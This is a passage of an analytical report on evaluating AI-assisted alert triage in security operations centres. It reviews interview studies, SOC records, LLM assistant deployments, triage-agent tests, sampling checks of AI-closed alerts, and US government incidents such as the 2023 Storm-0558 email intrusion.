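If analysts caught 60% of attacks with an ordinary display and 75% with an AI-assisted one, evaluators would need about 150 attack alerts under each display to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would need more if most of the alerts came from a few teams, because decisions within a team tend to be similar. A single exercise is unlikely to provide 300 attack alerts, but DOT&E assessed 16 exercises for effects on military missions in fiscal year 2025. If all of them used the same method, about 19 attack alerts from each would be enough.

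False alarms are harder to measure on a live network. If an analyst escalates activity that doesn't appear in the red team's log, she may have made a mistake or found a real intruder, so evaluators would have to investigate before calling it an error. An isolated copy of the network avoids this problem but removes much of the ordinary activity that makes alerts difficult to judge, such as a sergeant working nights at another base.

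Since August 2024, the Pentagon has required its organisations to prepare test plans for the broad cybersecurity products they buy and to send the plans to DOT&E for review. The requirement should cover many AI triage tools. But a test plan has limited value if the results don't affect later decisions. Evaluators tested JRSS under DOT&E-approved plans, and the Pentagon kept moving users onto it after the tests went badly.

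## What analysts say in interviews and surveys

Logs from a military exercise can show that an analyst closed the wrong alert, but rarely why. Interviewers can ask her why she closed it, what information she lacked and what she thinks of her tools. She can't tell them much about the attacks she missed, because she often doesn't know about them.

Most people interviewed in the published studies work outside defence, and many use tools that raise alerts by fixed rules. Two studies are closer to defence, one on explanations of a model's alert and the other on how government cyber teams report to commanders.

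### Explanations of a model's alert

For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2023) interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. Grov works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, but the participants' employer is anonymous and may not be military. Most participants had a master's degree, and on average they rated their own experience as high.

The study compared two alerts about a port scan, in which someone probes a machine to find out which network services it offers. A fixed rule, which participants could read, raised one alert because a single address had sent more than 50 packets in a second. A neural network raised the other, which participants saw on its own, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation listed the three inputs that had contributed most to the score and briefly said why they might matter.

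Participants thought the explanations gave them a better overview of the data. One said the explanations included values "I never would have thought of checking" and that starting with the most important values sped up the work. But participants in general did not think either the rule's alert or the model's was faster to analyse.

The unfamiliar inputs are also a reason for caution. SHAP ranked a rare protocol label first, followed by a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The neural network was trained on UNSW-NB15, the public dataset that Chowdhury and Tanvir used in their simulation, not on traffic these analysts knew. A surprising input could be a real sign of scanning or an artefact of how the dataset was generated, and the table gave analysts no way to tell which. The three inputs had importance values of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.09, next to a stated total of 8.2. If those figures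 are on the same scale, the table covered only about 5% of what went into the score.

Participants didn't think the explanations were enough to support a decision, and they were unsure how they could change the model's future predictions. They also thought the model's alert required more knowledge and analytical skill, partly because it involved more variables. Many wanted to understand how the model worked in general, not just why it had flagged this traffic. Eriksson and Grov had expected to hide such details from analysts, but reconsidered because of the interviews.

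Six US Navy analysts had similar trouble when they tried two machine-learning tools in an earlier study. They ran into missing documentation and inconsistent screens, according to *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023). Eriksson and Grov report that one analyst in that study lost trust in a system that gave only a prediction score.

The ten participants also described what they wanted from any alert, none of which SHAP or LIME can supply. They wanted it to lead to an action, name the technique it is meant to detect, and state where the sensor is, since a sensor behind a firewall picks up different traffic from one in front of it. They also wanted to know how often the rule or model had been right before, and what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type.

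### What reaches the commander

An analyst who escalates an alert has to convince people who will never see the logs. For *From Evidence to Decisions*, Raynor, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from three government organisations about how they report their findings. The practitioners were managers, analysts, infrastructure technicians and developers who respond to incidents or hunt for intruders, often on another organisation's network. Raynor is a US Air Force lieutenant colonel and Shrestha a US Army major. The interview questions covered reporting in general, not AI-generated alerts specifically.

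Participants described rewriting the same evidence for each audience. They used analogies for leaders without a technical background, and reports became less technical as they moved up the chain of command. Decision-makers wanted a clear account of risk and impact. Leaders also expected different formats, so teams reported the same information several times. One participant said the format sometimes mattered more than the information. Another worried that analysts who fill in a template stop looking for problems it doesn't mention.

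Each rewrite could lose the analyst's doubts, but Raynor and colleagues did not trace whether that happened. They cite earlier work by D'Amico and colleagues, who found that analysts under time pressure struggled to communicate uncertainty credibly. In the new interviews, participants said that teams had to earn the trust of the organisation they were helping, partly by using the right terms. This may be one reason for the difficulty, since a team that is still earning trust may be reluctant to open with what it doesn't know.

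Suppose the night analyst writes of the supply sergeant's login: "Unusual login, then a 40 MB download. About a 28% chance of account theft. Sergeant's location not yet confirmed." Tier 2 shortens this to "possible account theft on logistics server", and the morning brief lists "risk to fuel supply: high". None of these statements is false, but "high" describes the possible harm, not the chance of an attack. The commander can't tell from the brief that one phone call might settle the matter, so he may disconnect a server that nobody has attacked.

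Giving the commander a number would keep some of the uncertainty, but a number can also mislead. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* describes interviews with experts recruited partly through earlier projects for the US Coast Guard and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One policy-level expert in that 2021 study warned of "a false sense of precision" in ratings that rest on a single analyst's opinion, and called for agreed terms and methods. Mink and colleagues interviewed a manager who saw a model's confidence score as easy to communicate to the people responsible for risk. This is a problem if nobody has calibrated the score, because the score may be the only part of the alert that reaches the commander unchanged.

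A better brief would state the chance of an attack separately from its impact, along with what nobody has checked and how long checking would take. For the sergeant's login, it could read: "The login is probably legitimate, but nobody has confirmed it. We expect an answer in 15 minutes. Disconnecting the server now would stop fuel scheduling." A commander can then choose to wait. These interviews don't show how commanders respond to such wording. An exercise could easily test this by giving different versions to different staffs.

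### How analysts validate an alarm

The seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues studied checked alarms in much the same way. When the central log system raised an alarm, an analyst started with the tools she considered reliable. She looked for answers to questions such as whether the activity was still going on or what had been running on the server. Interviewees trusted an alarm more when several sources pointed to the same problem.

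Analysts often resolved an alert with a fact about the organisation rather than the traffic. In one SOC, analysts investigated a surge of network diagnostic messages and found that it came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them couldn't explain the messages either. Another SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. A senior analyst at the UK defence organisation recalled being caught out by a customer whose traffic stopped on Fridays, because he hadn't known which days the customer worked.

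A SHAP chart would not have resolved any of these cases. It might have shown that the word "drop" raised the score, but the analyst would still have needed to know what the company sold.

Defence centres may find this kind of knowledge especially hard to provide. One interviewee said that a customer's network diagrams can be classified above an analyst's clearance, so the analyst never sees them. An AI tool with access to those diagrams couldn't reveal them to her when explaining its verdict. It could give her a conclusion without the evidence, or pass the alert to someone with the right clearance. Passing it on is slower, but allows someone to check the reasoning.

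Analysts' incentives also differed between centres. Those who monitored networks for outside customers felt pressure to report anything suspicious, partly to avoid looking incompetent. They relied on written playbooks because each customer wanted something different. At the defence organisation's own SOC, the head of security said an analyst with a doubtful alarm could turn round and ask the manager sitting three feet away. Under the escalation rule, an outsourced analyst may use a low threshold because a missed attack would harm her employer's reputation, while the customer bears most of the burden of needless investigations.

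Alahmadi and colleagues used the interviews to define five properties of a usable alarm:

- Reliable: it detects a specific kind of activity and doesn't depend on details that soon change, such as an attacker's domain name.
- Explainable: the analyst can find out why the tool raised it.
- Analytical: it supports her own reasoning and lets her pursue further questions.
- Contextual: it takes account of the network, the business and its habits.
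- Transferable: the organisation can adapt the detection to its own network.

They present these as requirements for machine-learning tools, but the interviews were mostly about older tools, and only two of the 20 people in their survey used machine learning. Interviewees gave several reasons for the low uptake. One said there was no accreditation body for such models on government networks. The head of security at the defence organisation lacked historical data to train them on. A third interviewee expected false alarms because people don't behave the same way every day.

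Analysts most respected the alarms they had designed themselves. These alarms probably fit the network better, and the analysts also know what they designed them to detect. Rules written by someone else can be as hard to interpret as a model. A manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues described analysts searching for the person who wrote a rule to ask what it meant. A centre that buys a vendor's model may have nobody on site to ask, so it should appoint someone to answer questions about the model.

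### Doubts about machine-learning tools

The 18 practitioners in this last study are a poor sample of people who handle alerts. Only two had the job title of analyst, and seven were managers. Mink and colleagues list alert analysis as a task for just four, and they recruited more than half of the sample through a website for freelancers. The interviews are better evidence of how security staff choose machine-learning tools than of how they triage alerts.

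Wrong results were an important objection to such tools, separate from the difficulty of understanding them, which researchers often assume is why practitioners avoid them. Thirteen participants found the tools hard to use. False positives were the main complaint, and one manager said that frustrated customers would throw a product out immediately. Participants were less bothered by missed attacks because they reasoned that every tool misses some and that another tool might catch them.

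This asymmetry is understandable, because customers see every false positive but few of the missed attacks. But it rewards vendors for raising the alert threshold, which cuts false positives and lets more attacks through. A foreign intelligence service that avoids drawing attention would benefit most. Defence buyers can protect themselves by staging attacks to test products, so that misses count against the vendor too.

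Only four participants considered resistance to deliberate attack when they chose tools. They thought fixed rules were easier to evade, since an attacker can send traffic to see what gets through, but models were more vulnerable to attackers corrupting their training data. A military centre has more reason to worry about both, because a hostile state may be able to buy the same product and practise against it.

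Mink and colleagues also described four kinds of explanation to participants and asked whether they would help. Participants liked all four, though few had seen them in a security tool.

| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had already encountered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs that mattered most | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| The model's confidence | 14 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Similar past cases | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
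| The history of the suspicious file or address | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

Some participants wanted these explanations to check whether the model was working properly, and others wanted them to understand the attack. No participant thought a confidence score would help them understand the attack. One researcher added that "72% confidence" makes security people nervous because they want to be right or wrong. But an analyst who sees only "malicious" faces the same uncertainty without knowing how large it is.

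One engineer also feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. Something similar happened when Bono gave analysts false verdicts with plausible justifications. Another engineer wanted the tool to show how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. That would save time when the colleagues were right. But if they had been dismissing an intruder's logins, the next analyst would probably do the same, and the display would then count her decision as further support for dismissal.

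### What different roles want explained

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. The interviewees came from four continents and had one to seven years' experience. Some worked in government, but the published findings don't report them separately from people in banks and technology companies.

The nine Tier 1 interviewees wanted a short summary, known signs of attack and the next step to take. The 11 in Tier 2 preferred an account that linked alerts from different systems into one sequence of events. The four in Tier 3 wanted to know how the model worked, how uncertain it was and how its behaviour had changed. Four people are too few to represent senior analysts, though the preferences fit the work each tier does.

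Preferences varied with experience as well as job title. Several people with at least three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step advice or basic descriptions of attacks, but thought newcomers would value them. One compared a good explanatory display to a colleague talking a junior analyst through the case.

People in all these studies largely agreed on other points. They wanted alerts to include evidence they could check and information about their own organisation, such as what a server does and how its users normally behave. One senior interviewee, shown a model with 92% confidence that an email was phishing, wanted to know what that figure was based on, such as particular logs or past incidents. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues asked for cases from their own network in the last few months, because matches from anywhere in the world confused people.

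Analysts may seem to disagree about detail partly because they need different amounts at different times. Interviewees told Rastogi and colleagues that they skipped long explanations during urgent triage but wanted more when they wrote reports or investigated further. The experienced staff Eriksson and Grov interviewed weren't under time pressure, and they asked for more detail about the model. A centre could therefore show everyone a short explanation first and let anyone open the rest. Setting the level of detail by rank would be risky, because junior analysts would get a verdict and a recommended action but the least evidence for questioning either.

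Interviewees were uneasy about acting on a verdict that came with no reasons, and Rastogi and colleagues identify no circumstances in which interviewees would readily accept one. More worryingly, participants were willing to use less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. But analysts would seldom find out about real attacks they had wrongly dismissed.

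The same study proposes a "Trust–Explainability curve", on which trust rises as explanations become more detailed and then falls when there is too much detail. The published data don't show the fall. They give trust scores for ten analysts, each at two levels of complexity. The scores average 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, and every analyst's score is higher at the more complex of their two levels. Rastogi and colleagues left out some data for lack of space, so the unpublished data may show the fall. But they derived the scores from interview comments, and several of the "high complexity" comments praise clear instructions on what to do next. Analysts did complain about information overload, but it would take an experiment to find out where overload begins and whether it leads to worse decisions.

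### Why a preferred display may not improve decisions

In Eriksson and Grov's interviews, the alert was for a type of attack the model had learned to detect, so participants could say whether the explanation seemed useful but not whether it would have helped them reject a mistaken alert. An interviewer could learn more by including a mistaken alert with a convincing explanation and observing how participants respond before asking for their opinions.

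People's descriptions of their own work can also be incomplete. A manager told Mink and colleagues that he knew of nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating first. That may be true of blocking an address or disconnecting a server, but staff may not think of closing an alert as a reaction, though it is one. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 people agreed that human analysts could detect anomalies that automated systems miss, and one disagreed. They probably had real examples in mind, but would have found it much harder to think of anomalies they had missed themselves.

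Analysts may not use an explanation even if they like it. Fifteen of the 18 practitioners thought that highlighting the most important inputs would help, but the security team that Nyre-Yu and colleagues observed seldom opened charts that did this.

The wording of a question can change the answer too. In the same survey, 14 of 20 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives, which the question defined as detections when no security event had taken place. Some respondents may have counted benign triggers as well. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues in which SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. The findings may differ partly because people understood the term differently.

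Researchers usually depend on managers for access to analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues asked senior staff to pass on the survey and arrange the interviews, and one company had them interview several people together. This was probably the only way to reach analysts in some security operations centres, but it may have discouraged junior analysts from admitting that they close alerts unread.

Surveys of alert fatigue have further problems, especially when the sponsor sells triage software, because it benefits from high figures and often chooses the questions. Rastogi and colleagues open with the claim, taken from other publications rather than their own survey, that SOCs receive an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. Even if they are accurate, these figures don't show how many of the ignored alerts deserved attention, or whether analysts ignored them as duplicates or ran out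 of time.

Rastogi and colleagues report a pilot in which their own explanations cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert and raised "trust accuracy" from 64% to 82%, but they don't state how many analysts took part. "Trust accuracy" measured whether analysts' trust matched the model's confidence, so an analyst who fully trusted a confident but wrong verdict would have scored well.

Researchers can still use interviews to decide what to test. Eriksson and Grov argue that a model with more false alarms may be preferable if analysts find its alerts easier to understand. Suppose one model raises 100 false alarms a day that take ten minutes each, and another raises 150 that take six minutes each. The second takes up 900 minutes of analysts' time a day instead of 1,000. Which model is better also depends on how many real attacks analysts catch with each. A centre could measure this by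 giving its own staff alerts from both models that are already known to be real or false.

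## Records and observation of working security centres

If an analyst tells an interviewer that 99% of her alerts are worthless, researchers can check her claim only against her centre's records. Few centres let outsiders read their logs or watch their staff at work. The published studies come from a supercomputing centre, a university, a European company and the customers or staff of security firms, and none comes from a military SOC. Rules and conventional security tools raised most of the alerts in these studies, so the evidence on AI mainly concerns the language-model assistants that analysts used afterwards.

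### 14 million alerts at one research centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) classified the 14.4 million network alerts that monitoring software raised at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between December 2020 and July 2022. The organisation has over 17,000 active users and a nine-person security operations centre. An automatic system was already blocking many hostile addresses during the study period.

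| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About 99.99% of the alerts had no link to a known successful attack, so "99% false positives" is an understatement if all of these count as false. But they include alerts where the software correctly detected failed attacks or benign activity, such as scans by outside testers working with the centre.

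If the classification is correct, false alarms in the strict sense can come only from the unknown group and from about 2.7 million notices, counted as benign triggers, that reported only logging failures or additions to the network. Even if all of these were false alarms, the false-alarm share would be about 42%.

The 0.01% figure is also less reliable than it looks. All 1,114 alerts behind it came from three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. If that attack had triggered only a few alerts, the share could have been about one in a million. The total number of alerts is somewhat arbitrary too, because the software merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues undid the merging, they counted 49.5 million alerts for the same activity. Centres should therefore count attacks as well as alerts.

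Classifying the alerts took a lot of manual work by people who knew the network. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and hadn't documented.

Even after automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained. If all nine team members had done nothing but triage for eight hours a day, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert. The published figures don't show which alerts the team opened, but most can't have been investigated individually.

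The alerts also missed attacks. Network alerts led the SOC to seven of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners, other people or other tools discovered the remaining four, which all involved compromised accounts. In three of these, the intruder stole only a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails. An intrusion by a foreign spy with a stolen password could look much the same. The real miss rate may be higher, because the 11 include only attacks that someone discovered.

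Even a very strong signal can go unnoticed for hours. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in triggered no alert. Two minutes later, the server began scanning outside machines and triggered the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. By then the server had triggered about 1,100 alerts, whereas machines averaged 0.14 alerts in four hours.

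Staffing may explain some of these delays. The centre operates around the clock but has fewer people at night, and in its records of about 90 attacks since 2002, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Ranking alerts by rarity might also reduce delays, since the three most recent attacks all produced unusually rare combinations of alerts, but three attacks are too few to show that this would work in general.

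### Right verdicts with weak reasons

An alert log doesn't show whether an analyst closed an alert for a good reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe could explain their decisions. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own centre as true or false alarms and to write down why. They had their usual tools and the original logs with sensitive details removed, but they couldn't use AI or consult each other.

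| Case | Right verdicts, out of 12 | Right verdicts with an adequate explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated wireless traffic misread as malicious | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | 10 | 4 |

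The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. The explanation was wrong or too vague in 35 of those 60, and missing in three. That leaves 22 right verdicts with an adequate explanation, although the results for individual cases add up to 23.

Four of the six cases were false alarms, so calling every alarm false would have scored 67%, which makes the analysts' 83% accuracy less impressive. On the two real threats, they were right in 19 of 24 decisions.

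Analysts did not necessarily have the wrong reason in all 35 cases. Some just repeated the name of the alert. For the developer traffic, the only accepted explanation was "developer test", which one of the three reviewers rejected as too vague. The analysts had about five minutes per case and no reward for doing well. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have understood an alert but explained it badly.

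A weak reason can do harm even when the verdict is right. One analyst wrote that an action "was prevented, it is OK", but that reasoning is safe only if the intruder has no other way in. An analyst who closes the supply sergeant's alert because "people there often work nights" is right this week, but the same reasoning would lead her to close an alert about a thief using the account. If she records that reason in the ticket, colleagues may copy it.

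Participants often complained that information was missing, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the centre's equipment list, and they hadn't found it in the time they had. Neither experience nor confidence reliably improved performance. One of the weakest performers was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes without examining details such as addresses and domains. The best performers compared several fields in the logs and checked them against the equipment list. A tool that put those facts next to the alert might help more than one that only supplied a verdict.

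One of the answers used to score the analysts is uncertain. The researchers scored the Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, but according to a footnote, the machine should never have sent this traffic, which would make it a true alarm. Rescoring it that way would make nine right verdicts wrong and three wrong ones right, lowering accuracy to 75%. If researchers working closely with a SOC can't settle whether one alert in six is a true alarm, the labels on thousands of old tickets probably contain many errors.

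In a 2024 test by Kersten and colleagues, summarised by Moosmann and colleagues, four SOC practitioners each judged ten alerts with a new investigation tool. They got 36 of 40 right, and Kersten's team attributed three of the four errors to differences from the practitioners' normal set-up. The median investigation took ten minutes, though the practitioners had to think aloud, which slows people down. The nearest defence equivalent tested 30 professional analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory, but it used old simulated data and didn't assess their explanations.

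### Working shifts alongside the analysts

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two doctoral students joined a large university's security operations centre and worked regular Tier 1 shifts during about 14 months of fieldwork. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into another and waiting. Deciding whether an alert was real took only a small fraction of the time.

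*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) links the repetitive copying that analysts do for each alert to fatigue and staff turnover, and attributes the difficulty of automating it to inflexible tools. It cites a three-and-a-half-year anthropological study of several centres, which also traced analysts' difficulties to tensions among tools, procedures and the organisation's expectations. If this is right, cutting the number of alerts may not be enough to prevent burnout, because analysts would still have to do the same tedious copying for each remaining alert. Fieldwork can identify such a cause, but it can't measure how much burnout would fall if a centre removed it.

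The students built an AI companion to do the copying. It takes a ticket, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the owner of the device, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. It runs on a single computer inside the centre, so internal data never leaves the network. This would matter to a defence centre handling classified information.

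In the first four weeks, analysts tried the companion on only three tickets, because it reported its findings as text and they couldn't tell whether the model had invented them. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up, as analysts do in their own reports. Analysts used it on another 105 tickets over the next two months. Of the 108 reports they filed in total, 98 reused at least part of the companion's draft.

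The published totals also make it possible to work out how often analysts changed its verdicts.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 38 | 38 | Not possible | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | Not possible |

Many of the changes came from analysts' local knowledge. Of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which can look suspicious but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. At least one other change corrected a clear mistake, in which the companion reported a malware sample as if it were on the machine when the alert's documentation had only cited it as an example. A genuine screenshot of the malware's page would not have been evidence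 of an infection.

The agreement on all 38 benign verdicts is harder to interpret because nobody independently re-examined the tickets. All 38 alerts may have been harmless, or some analysts may have seen a tidy report and stopped looking. Managers had also limited the companion to experienced analysts, who chose which alerts to use it on, so the result is weak evidence of how novices would handle a full queue.

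### Ten months of questions to a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to a general chatbot, GPT-4, between May 2023 and March 2024. Only about 4% of the queries asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. About 31% concerned computer commands, often asking what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code.

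Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make decisions themselves. That may be true, but the set-up also discouraged analysts from asking GPT-4 for a verdict. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it would often have lacked the information needed to determine whether an unusual command was normal for a customer.

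An explanation can also influence the decision of an analyst who didn't ask for a verdict. GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour when it explained a command. If it described a routine maintenance script as an attempt to avoid detection, an analyst could escalate the alert and still feel that the decision was her own. The study didn't assess GPT-4's answers, so it can't show how often this happened.

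Of the 45 analysts, 34 were light users, while one sent about 600 queries. Some stopped after apparent failures, including one who had received two wrong answers in a row, but others continued despite errors. Daily use rose from fewer than 10 queries in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, which suggests that some analysts found the tool worthwhile.

The study doesn't show that the analysts made better decisions, because it has no data on accuracy or speed. It also didn't measure fatigue, although CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part, says in its announcement *AI cybersecurity study* that such models can help analysts "while reducing fatigue".

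### Faster closure and better decisions

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), published by Microsoft, studied organisations using the company's Copilot in live operations. It found that adopting the tool was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident. The estimate held under several modelling choices.

Unlike Microsoft's randomised trials, this study can't establish that Copilot caused the change. An organisation that buys an AI assistant may also be hiring staff or replacing other tools. Bono, Grana and Xu acknowledge that they couldn't rule out such explanations.

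A shorter resolution time may not be an improvement. Suppose a team spends an average of 60 minutes on each of 100 incidents, then starts closing 40 of every 100 after one minute because an AI labels them harmless. The average falls to about 36 minutes, a 39% reduction, whether or not any of the 40 were real attacks.

How often a team reopens incidents is a better measure, because reopening one suggests that the first decision was wrong or incomplete. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, found that adopting generative AI was associated with a significantly lower chance of reopening, a result they describe as robust. They couldn't rule out other causes either. Teams also reopen an incident only if somebody notices a problem, so both measures improve when an analyst closes a case while an intruder remains hidden.

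The university's companion saved its heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of the time they spent on each ticket. The estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long tickets took without the companion. The saving is plausible because the companion took over copying that had used up much of each shift. If analysts spend the time they save on doubtful alerts, their decisions could improve, but nobody has measured this.

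### When an AI closes or ranks alerts first

Most 2026 evaluations of AI agents that do first triage use recorded or simulated attacks, so their results describe the agents and not the people who work with them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored just below GPT-5, recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alerts. GPT-4o-mini missed seven attacks and mistook 18 false alerts for attacks.

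Newer models may well do better, but a test of this size is too small to show that a model is good enough, even if it scores perfectly. A model that catches 50 out of 50 attacks could still miss up to about one in 17 in the long run. If a model wrongly escalated 8% of the Illinois centre's 13,800 remaining daily alerts, which was Claude's error rate in the test, analysts would receive about 1,100 needless escalations a day.

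*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* uses a more realistic test, in which an agent starts with one alert and must search a live log system for evidence, although the attacks are still recordings from existing datasets. Ndichu and colleagues recommend fixing the share of attacks that a filter may miss, then measuring how much of the queue it removes. They also recommend training the filter on older alerts, testing it on newer ones and reporting how its performance declines over time.

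When such an agent screens alerts before analysts do, they can correct its mistake if it passes on a harmless alert, but they never see the alert if it closes one about a real attack. Analysts may come to think that the AI is overcautious, because every mistake they see is a needless escalation.

The university study shows how this could happen. If the companion had automatically closed the 38 tickets it judged benign, the analysts' recorded verdicts would have been the same. On the other 70 tickets, analysts chose a less serious verdict than the companion 34 times and a more serious one twice. Retraining the companion on those corrections would mostly make it rate tickets as less serious, and the corrections would not include any attack it had closed.

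Disagreement would also become rare. Analysts who no longer see routine alerts may lose the knowledge of normal activity that let them recognise the students' tunnels, and new analysts might never acquire it. None of these studies followed analysts long enough after automation to measure such a loss, but a defence centre with short postings has particular reason to look for it.

### Checking a sample of closed alerts

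A centre can find some of the AI's hidden mistakes by having analysts investigate a sample of the alerts the AI closes. Suppose an AI closes 9,000 alerts in a month, and nine of them are real attacks. Analysts investigate 300 chosen at random, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. The sample has only a 26% chance of including at least one of the nine attacks. If the analysts find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the closed alerts were real attacks, which could still mean up to about 90 attacks.

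If the AI keeps making mistakes at the same rate, repeating the sample every month for ten months gives a 95% chance of including at least one missed attack. But ten months is a long time to leave an intruder in a military network, and the results are hard to combine if a vendor changes the model every few weeks.

Sampling is more efficient when the centre checks a larger share of the alerts where a mistake would do most harm. Suppose 600 of the closed alerts concern critical servers, and six of the nine missed attacks are among them. The centre could take 200 of its 300 checks from this group and 100 from the other 8,400.

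| How the centre chooses and checks 300 alerts | Chance of finding at least one missed attack |
| --- | --- |
| At random from all 9,000, with perfect reviewers | 26% |
| 200 from critical servers and 100 from the rest, with perfect reviewers | 92% |
| The same 200 and 100, with reviewers who recognise 79% of attacks | About 85% |

The 79% in the last row is the rate at which analysts recognised the two real threats in the study by Moosmann and colleagues. Focusing on critical servers helps only if attacks are concentrated there. The other 100 checks are still necessary because an intruder may start with an unimportant machine that nobody watches.

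Because the sampling is uneven, the centre has to weight each alert it checks by the number of closed alerts it represents, which is three for alerts on critical servers and 84 for the others, to estimate the total number of missed attacks. If reviewers find two missed attacks on critical servers and none elsewhere, the estimate is six. The true number could be much higher, because one missed attack among the other 100 alerts checked would have added 84 to the estimate.

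The centre should mix the sample of alerts closed by the AI into the normal queue, so that reviewers judge them without knowing the AI has closed them. Reviewers should check these alerts soon after the AI closes them, while there is still time to stop an intruder.

The centre also has to keep the evidence behind its alerts. In Illinois, the merged scanning alerts left out the addresses of the machines under attack, and the SOC deleted the connection logs after two years, although they could have identified those machines. If an AI filter keeps only a summary such as "routine login, no action", a reviewer can judge whether the summary makes sense but can't check whether it is true.

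## Government incidents in which people misread, dismissed or acted on alerts

Records of routine triage seldom include a serious attack, while official reviews and news reports of major incidents describe only a few alerts in detail, chosen because of how they turned out. In four US government cases, people responded to warnings very differently. State Department analysts investigated a doubtful alert and found Chinese spies, while analysts on a Homeland Security network dismissed alerts about a real intruder. A small development agency destroyed equipment over a minor infection. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, a contractor exposed passwords online and automated warnings went unanswered. None of these incidents happened in a military SOC, though State and Homeland Security hold information that foreign intelligence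 services want.

### "Big Yellow Taxi" at the State Department

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's SOC noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day, a rule that staff had nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a Microsoft log of access to cloud mailboxes. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false positives before, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

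The analysts knew a good deal about what the rule looked for, because their SOC had three years' experience of unusual mailbox access and had used the log to list every application that opened staff mailboxes. The SOC's alerts could therefore identify the application and give details of the mailboxes involved.

They rated the alert a moderate-level event and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. CISA specialists, already at the department for a routine search for intruders, began collecting data. The analysts soon realised that the people affected were supporting the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing, which made an innocent explanation less likely. By 19 June, after working through a holiday weekend, they had confirmed that an intruder had opened six accounts.

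Nobody yet understood how the intruders were getting in. Microsoft first assumed that they had stolen credentials or compromised someone's device. It later discovered that they were forging login tokens with a 2016 Microsoft signing key that could open almost any mailbox in its cloud email service. Britain's NCSC, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days gathering victims' devices to test a theory that proved wrong. If the State Department's analysts had needed to name the method of attack before escalating, they would probably have named the wrong one or waited.

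Investigators identified 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, downloaded about 60,000 emails from State alone. They got into six more State accounts between 21 and 24 June, even after the alert was recognised, because shutting them out depended on Microsoft invalidating its own key.

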